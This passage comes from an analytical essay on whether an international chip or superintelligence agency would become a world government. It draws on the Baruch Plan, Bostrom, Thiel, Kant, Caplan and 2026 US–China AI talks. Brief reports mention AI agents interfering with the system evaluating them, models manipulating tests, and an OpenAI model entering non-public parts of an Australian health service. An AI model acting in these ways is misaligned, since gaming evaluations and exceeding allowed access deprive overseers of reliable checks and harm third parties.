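Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days after Baruch's speech. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed that states ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws, a committee would study ways to check compliance, and the veto would stay. On the main points this was nearly the opposite of Baruch's plan, although Guerreschi calls it a "similar proposal".

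Each plan's order of steps favoured the country that proposed it. Only the United States had bombs, so under Gromyko's plan it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and let the Americans keep their bombs until a later stage, which they never clearly defined. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much.

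The Soviet position softened somewhat. Gromyko had said that the inspection Baruch wanted was incompatible with sovereignty. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In 1947 the Soviet side accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans may have missed an opening by not asking which cases those were. But the Soviet Union would accept only periodic visits, proposed little for dealing with hidden plants, and insisted throughout on national ownership.

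Ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in 1948. According to the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949), the Commission had concluded by July 1949 that the differences were "irreconcilable at the Commission level". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August.

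*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, treats the Baruch Plan's failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, even when it would be good for humanity. That is partly right, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", and the record supports them. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The American government had lost hope in the talks by mid-1946 and continued them for propaganda. It tested bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech, and it depended on the bomb for defence because it had sent most of its army home. Since both governments wanted the bomb, they would probably have rejected a much more modest plan too. The failure is therefore poor evidence either that Baruch asked for too much power or that a weaker body would have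 been accepted.

### Russell and Einstein

Controlling one weapon does not remove states' reasons for wanting it. Baruch told the Commission that a country giving up a winning weapon would need protection from other weapons too, and perhaps from war itself. He had already asked to negotiate general disarmament, but James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told him that would be a serious mistake.

In *The Bomb and Civilisation*, published less than two weeks after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that either war or civilisation had to stop. He therefore wanted an international authority to take over all uranium, all bombs and all the plants for making them, with enough troops to guard them. A year later, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*, he called for an international government "that really governs". It would have the only air force and the only battleships,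 settle all disputes between nations, and treat any obstruction of its inspectors as a cause for war. To stop national loyalties from forming inside its army, no unit larger than a company would be of one nationality.

Albert Einstein proposed a more limited world government in *Einstein on the Atomic Bomb*, an interview in *The Atlantic* in November 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain would found it and hand it all their military strength, but could keep their different economic systems. It would need only one further power, to intervene where a minority was oppressing a majority and so creating the conditions for war. Einstein feared that it might become tyrannical, but he feared another war more. His government would have had an army but no mines, the reverse of the Acheson-Lilienthal authority, so it isn't obvious which is more of a government.

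Neither Einstein nor Russell had a good plan for starting such a body. Einstein suggested asking the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution, which might have reassured it. But when he repeated the case for world government in 1947, four prominent Soviet scientists replied that it was a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. Russell thought that if the Soviet Union refused to join, the West should apply pressure even at the risk of war, because he expected the Soviets to give way. His plan risked starting the nuclear war it was meant to prevent, and threatening war over data centres would carry the same risk.

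### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), which defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and has effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. The term is wider than "world government". It covers a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a sufficiently powerful machine, and *Superintelligence* (2014) added that it could also cover a strong set of global norms that included effective means of enforcement. Bostrom expected that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, good or bad.

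*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is his argument for why people might need one. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people cannot put a ball back and do not know what is left in the urn.

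The next premise describes the world as it is now, which Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way of solving coordination problems between states, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

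The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves this condition. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

Black balls come in several types, and the type determines the remedy.

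| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration | What would mainly help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it | A nuclear first strike that disarms the enemy | Global governance |
| 2b | Many actors each do a little damage that adds up to devastation | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, with policing |
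| 0 | Nobody realises the danger until it is too late | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution before the discovery |

Bostrom considers four options: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing extremely well and governing globally. He thinks a general halt to technology is hardly feasible. Changing motives would not be enough for type 1. If one person in a million would use an easy bomb, the world has about 8,000 such people, and an education campaign that won over nine-tenths of them would leave 800. That leaves policing and governance. His most extreme illustration of policing is a "freedom tag" worn around everyone's neck, with cameras and microphones that software monitors for forbidden activity. If some states would not police this closely at home, someone would have to make them, so type 1 could require global governance as well.

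He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts the need for policing and governance as one consideration among others.

### What kind of danger an AI race is

A race between a few governments with enormous data centres looks most like type 2a, because each of these powerful actors has a reason to go ahead even though the combined result may be terrible. It also has something of type 0, because the disaster, unlike a first strike, would be unintended, and some of those taking part do not believe it will happen. If the danger is mostly type 0, honest research that convinced the governments it was real would greatly reduce it, since none of them gains anything from building a machine that kills its own population.

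For type 2a, an authority can restrain a handful of states and companies without watching everyone. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, argues in *Agents of Doom* (2021) that a small number of powerful states, militaries and companies produce most catastrophic risks. That seems right for chips at present, and it makes the freedom tag irrelevant.

It may not stay right. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP today. A good gaming card sustaining 10^14 operations a second would do about 3 × 10^21 in a year, roughly 300,000 times too few. If better methods cut the requirement threefold each year, a year's work on that card would be enough in about eleven and a half years. If they cut it 60-fold each year, as MIRI's team has suggested, it would be enough in about three. The danger would then be type 1, and an agency that watched only large data centres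 could not contain it.

The argument calls for a general government only if it is meant to cover every dangerous technology. Bostrom's world needs a general ability to act because nobody knows which technology will be the next black ball, and a new treaty for each one might come too late. Someone worried only about superintelligence already knows which activity to control, and needs effective power over that activity alone. An agency with only that power would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, since it would have no say over taxes or territory. But its control would still have to be effective against the strongest states, and Baruch never found a way to guarantee that.

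### The nuclear record as a reply

The world has survived without following Russell's advice, and states have limited nuclear weapons without a world government, though incompletely. ControlAI points to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped some of their missiles while remaining bitter rivals. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has around 12,000 now. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, partly because of the IAEA, a much weaker body than the one Baruch proposed. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and applies this lesson to AI.

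This is good evidence against Russell's belief that a great war was certain without an international government, but weaker evidence that the arrangement is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 percent in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the world would have had about a 2 percent chance of avoiding one. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 46 percent, so the record is consistent with that level of risk. The limits can also lapse, as happened in February 2026 when New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired.

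Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, takes a position between Russell's and the optimists'. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that nuclear weapons have made a world of fully independent states too dangerous, but that a world state with a monopoly of force would also be dangerous. He proposes that states bind one another through deep arms control, with no authority above them. Applied to chips, this would resemble MIRI's second design with more protection for smaller countries.

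All comparisons to nuclear weapons are flawed because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. The limits on nuclear weapons could therefore fail nine times and still count as a fair success. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a ban on it could not fail even once, because deterrence would have no time to work after a country built one. People who think an early superintelligence would be dangerous but survivable can reasonably accept controls as imperfect as the nuclear ones. Those who agree with MIRI need much stricter controls, although they can also expect self-interest to help more, since a government that shared their view would not want to cheat.

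## The view that such a body would lead to a world government and should be refused

Some people accept Bostrom's argument that reliably controlling a dangerous technology would take power over the whole world, but think nobody should have that power, even for a good purpose. They would therefore reject a chip agency, either because it would already be a world government or because it would help create one.

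### Thiel on fear as a route to power

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance-software company Palantir, is the best-known holder of this view. In Christian prophecy the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world before it ends, and Thiel uses the name for any person or system that aims at a single world state. His argument does not depend on the theology. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discussed two old stories in which the Antichrist takes over the world with hypnotic speeches, which he found implausible. He thought the atomic bomb had since supplied a better explanation, which is that people who are frightened enough of the end of the world will accept a ruler who offers "peace and safety", however much power he asks for.

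Thiel then discussed Bostrom's proposal of global governance with extremely effective policing. To stop people from programming a dangerous AI, he said, the authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He said it couldn't leave much to local government, because it would make all decisions about human survival itself. He compared such a government to "East Germany with no escape". He added that it might fail anyway, and that an AI could still go mad under it.

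In June 2025 Peter Thiel told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that global control of computing power would mean a world government that logged every keystroke. He returned to the subject that autumn in four private lectures in San Francisco, which Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes from recordings. According to Fortune (2026), he believes calls for far-reaching regulation and stronger global institutions foreshadow a world government that could suppress dissent and freeze innovation. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he was still making the case in Nashville in autumn 2026.

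Fear sometimes works the way Thiel describes. An agency whose job is to prevent extinction can answer nearly any complaint about its powers by pointing out what is at stake. Thiel was less convincing when he told the Hoover Institution that people should worry far more about a world state than about catastrophe, because nobody was worrying about a world state. Neglect is a good reason to start thinking about a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. The danger of a world state is also less neglected now that the American president speaks against "globalist" regulation at summits.

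Critics often reply by pointing to Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and USC Dornsife describes him as a chief supplier of government surveillance through Palantir. His interests are a reason to check his claims carefully, and Palantir's business shows that surveillance can spread without any world body. Neither point shows that he is wrong about what a world body would do.

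Thiel also thinks that stopping technology is politically dangerous. Without growth, he argued, people would fight over a fixed amount of wealth, and politics would become nastier and more autocratic. A cap on chips would have an economic cost. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that world trade has been growing at 4.6 percent, largely because of the boom in AI investment. But MIRI's drafts would keep existing chips and models in use, so the world would lose only some of its growth.

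### The American refusal

The United States government also rejects global control of AI, mostly for other reasons. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He described concern about existential risk as an ideological fixation that endangered progress. Unlike Thiel, he was not weighing a real danger of extinction against a danger of tyranny. If the danger from AI is small, even a slight risk of tyranny is reason enough to refuse the agency, but someone who takes the danger seriously needs a further argument for refusing it.

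The American government supports some international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system.

Trump repeated the refusal on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, but reports of his words differ. Castillo and Kurtenbach, writing for the Associated Press, have him opposing "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) has "globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his name for AI in general. IANS's *Trump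 opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording and takes his remarks from White House pool reports, which one journalist writes on behalf of the others. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) translates the whole sentence into Turkish, with the word for "globalist" where Business Standard and IANS have "robust".

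He more likely said "globalist", because the reports of "robust" may all come from one pool reporter who misheard. If he did say "robust", his objection would also cover strict regulation in the United States. He would oppose an international chip agency either way.

Trump's opposition is a serious practical obstacle, because no chip agreement can work without the United States. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, but that commits China to very little.

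### Kant and Caplan on a state without rivals

Immanuel Kant opposed a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that separate states, even with the risk of war between them, are better than a single power that has absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He proposed instead a league of free states that would keep the peace without ruling its members. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he added that the members could dissolve such a union at any time.

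Kant therefore had no objection to treaty bodies in general. He would have found it harder to accept MIRI's first design, which requires a state to give up its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment before it can leave.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more recent case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Caplan found that popular revolt had little to do with the end of the twentieth century's totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, the old leaders died and their successors eventually lost faith in the system, partly because they could see how badly their own country compared with richer and freer ones. A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemies and no better-run neighbours. If new technology also let its rulers live much longer or screen their successors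 for loyalty, it might last indefinitely. Caplan suggested that this could be worse than extinction.

He also admitted that his odds involved guesswork, but he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one.

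Kant expected a world state to fall apart, but Caplan fears that it would last. Modern surveillance makes Caplan's fear more plausible, because distance no longer weakens a government as it did when Kant wrote in 1795.

Winning the AI race would also leave the winner without rivals. Forethought's researchers think that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, and Caplan's reasoning would apply to that project too. Refusing the agency protects against tyranny only if no country or company pulls far ahead. Trump doesn't seem to want a close race. He told the APEC leaders that he was proud of America's position as the world leader in AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Someone who fears unchecked power can consistently oppose both a world state and a decisive American victory, but they would then have to explain what keeps the race close and why several evenly matched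 racers would avoid the disaster that MIRI predicts.

### Would the agency already be a government?

A chip agency would leave every country with its own army, taxes and borders, so the number of countries, on which Caplan's estimates depend, would stay the same. Opponents who use his argument or Kant's against the agency must also show that it would be a government from the start, that it would grow into one, or that a dominant state would use it as a tool. Each claim depends on different facts.

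Thiel's remark about keystrokes implies that the agency would be a government from the start. He would be right if anyone could build dangerous AI on an ordinary computer, because the agency would then have to watch every computer. At present nobody can build it that way. MIRI's drafts cover clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and if a good gaming card does a quarter of the useful work of an H100, a hobbyist would need 64 such cards to reach that size. The drafts' restrictions on research are more intrusive, because they apply to what people study and publish, but they affect only one field.

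Better training methods could change this within years, and MIRI accepts that a narrow agency would then no longer be enough. On this point, MIRI and Thiel disagree mainly about timing.

The remote off switch in MIRI's second design could also let the agency govern in practice, whatever its legal powers. The drafters could remove the switch, but the limits would then be harder to enforce.

### Would it grow into one?

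The agency could grow into a government only if somebody wanted it to have more power and nobody could stop them. Thiel's account of fear explains why people would want this. The agency's supporters can say after a scare that it needed more power, and after a quiet year that its power is working. International bodies have widened their remits before, and this one would have an unusually good excuse, because it would have to watch smaller clusters as training methods improved.

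It is harder to believe that nobody could stop the agency from becoming a world government. It would need taxes, troops and authority over matters unrelated to AI, and the United States and China would have to let it have them. The American government currently won't accept even a limited body. It is much easier to imagine an agency that extends its control of computing until it monitors home computers, without acquiring an army or the power to tax. That would fall short of a world government, but people would still have good reason to refuse it.

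The risk also depends on how long the agency lasts. If it had a 0.5 percent chance each year of turning into a world government, to use an invented figure, the risk would be about 5 percent over ten years and about 18 percent over forty. Scher and colleagues at MIRI think their halt might last decades, and neither of MIRI's drafts has an end date. If Caplan is right that a single world state would have a 25 percent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, forty years of the agency would carry about a 4.5 percent risk of one. A person who thinks the halt would lower the chance of extinction by more than 4.5 percentage points should accept it, unless they also think lasting tyranny would be much worse than extinction.

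An agreement that lapsed every ten years unless each member renewed it would reduce the risk. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people who don't believe in free trade should always negotiate trade treaties, because they will hold out for better terms. Likewise, if people who distrust international bodies negotiated a chip treaty, it would probably expire sooner and be easier to leave than MIRI's. But an easier exit would also help a country that wanted to leave and start racing.

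### Would a dominant state use it as a tool?

A state could use the agency this way if it could steer the agency's decisions and the other members could neither overrule it nor leave. The agency would also have to give that state something the state does not already have. The United States already controls much of the supply of AI chips. In the days before Trump's speech, his Commerce Department issued a rule that requires data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for advanced American chips, Business Standard reports. The rule is meant to keep China and other adversaries from using computing power abroad. Experts told the Associated Press that the week's restrictions had closed a loophole that gave access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

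None of those five countries had a vote on the American rule. For them, the alternative to an agency may be more American control. An agency like the one in MIRI's first design, in which every member votes in the Conference, would give them some say. Under the second design, they would answer to China as well as the United States and still have no vote.

However, an agency would offer a dominant state some new advantages. If that state steered the inspectors, it could learn what its rivals were running in their data centres and use the agency's findings to make an attack look lawful. A freeze on chip numbers would also preserve the lead of whichever country had the most chips at the start. A country that was behind would have the same complaint the Soviet Union had about Baruch's plan.

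Thiel sees this danger in his own country too. According to the Guardian's account of his 2025 lectures, he called the United States the natural candidate both to build a world state and to resist one. The theologian Wolfgang Palaver objects to relying on any such protector. His *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) replies to Thiel and others who think Christians need a political power to hold off world government, and he warns in the title that such a power can become an empire. The United States needed no international agency to impose the licensing rule for data centres in five other countries, which is a small example of what a dominant state can do.

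## The view that states can slow the race without a central body

Governments already restrict AI hardware together without an international agency. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan tightened their export rules on chipmaking machines, largely in line with American rules, without a treaty or an inspectorate. Some people conclude that a single agency and a world government are not the only options. They think states can manage AI through national regulators, trade rules and deals between the leading powers, without giving much authority to any central body.

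A mutual slowdown would be harder than the 2023 controls, which held back a rival, China, and cost the Dutch and Japanese only some sales. Each government would have to hold back its own companies and believe that the others were doing the same.

### Many institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way. One treaty covers greenhouse gases and another the ozone layer, a panel of scientists assesses the evidence, and separate funds pay for projects. For AI, various bodies would pool scientific knowledge, set standards, share the benefits with poorer countries and protect collective security. Membership could vary with the subject, and work could begin before states had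 negotiated a treaty.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, oppose an IAEA-style body for similar reasons and take the internet as their model. No central authority runs the internet, and loose groups of engineers, companies and others agree on the standards that let networks connect. Kerry and colleagues like the duplication, because if one institution fails, another may succeed. They admit that the internet's engineers had to add security and privacy later.

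Under such a system, whichever institution or coalition took on the security work would count the chips. Others might check the count, and states would impose any penalties, alone or in groups. The Carnegie researchers concede that this can leave gaps, and that unhappy countries can go "forum shopping", turning to a friendlier body or founding a new one.

For most AI problems these faults are tolerable. If three bodies write rules for AI hiring tools and one set is poor, the harm is limited. The faults matter more for chip limits, because overlapping institutions could be quite good at monitoring an agreement but rather bad at enforcing it. Suppose five institutions watch the same data centres and each has an even chance of noticing a violation. At least one will notice about 97 percent of the time. But if each controls a different part of the chip supply and has a 90 percent chance of enforcing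 the limits, all five will do so only about 59 percent of the time, and a determined cheat needs just one to fail.

### Closing markets to countries that fail

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries whose regulators hold AI companies to agreed minimum standards. The IAIO would still be an international body, but a limited one, because national regulators would oversee the companies. One reason for this division is that governments with leading AI companies fear that foreign inspectors would take trade secrets. Countries without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

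Other governments would punish uncertified countries by refusing imports whose supply chains included those countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell them AI chips. Each state would normally prefer to let others bear the cost of sanctions, so Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some notice, a country should have to write the penalties into its own law to keep its certificate. A country that went on trading with an offender would then risk losing access to everyone else's market. This is probably the cleverest idea in any of the designs that avoid a strong agency.

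Aviation, one of the models proposed for this approach, shows that it can work. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards, and national authorities license the airlines. In May 2021 the American regulator judged that Mexico's oversight fell short of those standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until September 2023. Other countries can also act against a leading state. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China and then the European Union grounded the plane before the United States did. But they acted only after the two crashes had killed 346 people, and a ban on superintelligence would have to work before the first disaster.

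Trade penalties also work best on countries whose trade others can do without. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and is another of Trager and colleagues' models, has in recent years kept only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on its blacklist. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it. If the United States lost its IAIO certificate, every other member would have to refuse goods that American AI had helped to design or make. Those goods would by now account for a large part of world trade, and members would be more likely to abandon the rule than apply it.

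The restriction to civilian AI may be an even bigger gap in a race towards superintelligence. The design leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could escape oversight by moving a project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues think military limits are desirable but will take longer, and their main aim is to bring consistent safety rules to the industry. For chips, they recommend only exploring a registry of owners with a unique number for each piece of hardware.

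The IAIO scores at most one point out of six on the marks of government. It gets half a point because countries that never joined would face its penalties, and perhaps another half if it could raise its own standards. It is therefore much easier to keep separate from a world government than MIRI's agency, but it also does much less.

### Audits and brakes

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposed a treaty that comes closer to a slowdown. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would need audits of their behaviour and of their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

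The treaty would set a threshold for the FLOP used in a training run, so the institutes would need reliable figures from developers. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals put this threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. They also report that the science of testing AI models is immature. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An institute could therefore find it hard to prove that a pause was necessary, unless the treaty required developers to prove that their models were safe.

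The power to pause makes this treaty strong, but it also makes the network more like an agency. If the network could stop a training run in California over the American government's objection, it would have much the same power over companies as MIRI's first design. Otherwise, the United States would in effect decide for itself when to pause. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues listed in early 2025 belonged to the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union, so the network would have to add China to slow the main race.

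Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired the FATF's risk group, starts with the United States and China in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She thinks a permanent speed limit for AI is unrealistic and that governments should negotiate when to slow down. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop before anyone reached it. Neither government gains from losing control of its own systems, so they would not first have to agree about censorship or military AI.

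Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the better choice. Independent evaluators working inside AI companies could do part of the checking, but she points out that they cannot reassure a foreign government that no other project exists.

Her warning signs would be harder to monitor than chips. Outsiders may be able to detect a jump in chip use from purchases and electricity consumption, but they cannot easily tell how much of a company's research is done by AI, or whether a model has begun to manipulate tests. A pact based on these signs could therefore need more intrusive inspection than one based on counting hardware.

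Some of the signs have arguably appeared already. For example, AI is doing a growing share of AI research. Wagman also describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Governments signing the pact today would have to slow down immediately or set the thresholds above what has already happened.

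| Design | Who counts | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping institutions | Whichever body or coalition takes on the work | Several bodies, none in charge | States, alone or in groups |
| Trager and colleagues' IAIO | National governments, if they set up a chip registry | National regulators check companies, and the IAIO checks countries | Other states, by closing their markets |
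| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Developers and institutes, by training run | National safety institutes | The network orders a pause, which governments would have to enforce |
| Wagman's pact | Both sides, with chip use as one warning sign | Evaluators in companies, plus some check between states | Probably the other parties |

### What the companies offered in September 2026

Companies could also slow down without waiting for governments. In early September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called publicly for "pacing the frontier". Wagman reports that Amodei wanted action inside companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. According to the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), by 14 September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made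 new commitments that amounted to a proposed slowdown.

Such promises can take effect quickly, and the people making them know the technology well. But a company that checks itself has a conflict of interest, and its American rivals can catch up if they don't make the same promise. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, similarly argues that an accord President Trump promoted leaves AI companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. None of this binds Chinese companies, so the promises depend on what the US and Chinese governments do.

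### What Washington and Beijing agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. After the leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the sociologist Junmin Wang wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the summit looked "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. In New York that September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, offered Chinese officials a proposal for an AI incident alert system. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade talks.

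President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is nearly the same. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it as saying the next exchange would take place "by November", where the Chinese text has "in November". The American version also calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI.

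Neither government's wording on the dialogue and the channel includes a limit on chips, a right to inspect or a secretariat to work between meetings. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify this, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The same article mentions that in June an OpenAI model in internal training and testing entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. The published terms don't settle whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an incident.

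Bessent set out the American agenda in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

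Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts differ on what they agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no guardrails, and reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate on safety risks and always keep AI under human control.

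The guardrails may be the military rule that Bessent described on television the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. But he also described a much narrower rule, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Using a drone that chose its own target might break the first version but not the second. Either version would go further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither would slow the training of new models.

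Meanwhile, the United States was tightening its controls on chips, including those in foreign data centres. Bessent said that China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, although it had ordered few. He also called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi held another meeting, in Shenzhen with President Putin of Russia, but reached no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

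It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, and Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention a round. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the two countries should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the round.

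These talks show that two rivals can set up a communication channel fairly quickly without an international agency. Neither has agreed to slow down, so the talks are not yet evidence that rivals can do that without an agency. On MIRI's six-stage path, such channels come two stages before any limits.

### What is lost without a common inspector

Without a common inspector, each government has to rely on its own intelligence. This can be enough, as it was for the American and Soviet missile treaties, if cheating is easy to see and the two sides start with some trust. The government in the earlier example would hold back only if it was more than 60 percent sure that its rival was doing the same. Suppose it starts out 50 percent sure, and its spies and satellites would catch a cheating rival 30 percent of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to only about 59 percent, so it races.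 If a joint inspectorate doubled the chance of catching a cheat to 60 percent, finding nothing would raise its confidence to about 71 percent, and it would hold back.

In this example, a detection rate of just over a third is enough, and a good intelligence service might well achieve that for clusters of 10,000 chips. A more suspicious government, which started out only 30 percent sure, would need a rate of about 71 percent. American and Chinese officials are probably more like the suspicious government, and small clusters are much harder to find. The calculation also assumes no false alarms. These would be a particular problem without an inspector whom both sides trusted to clear an innocent country.

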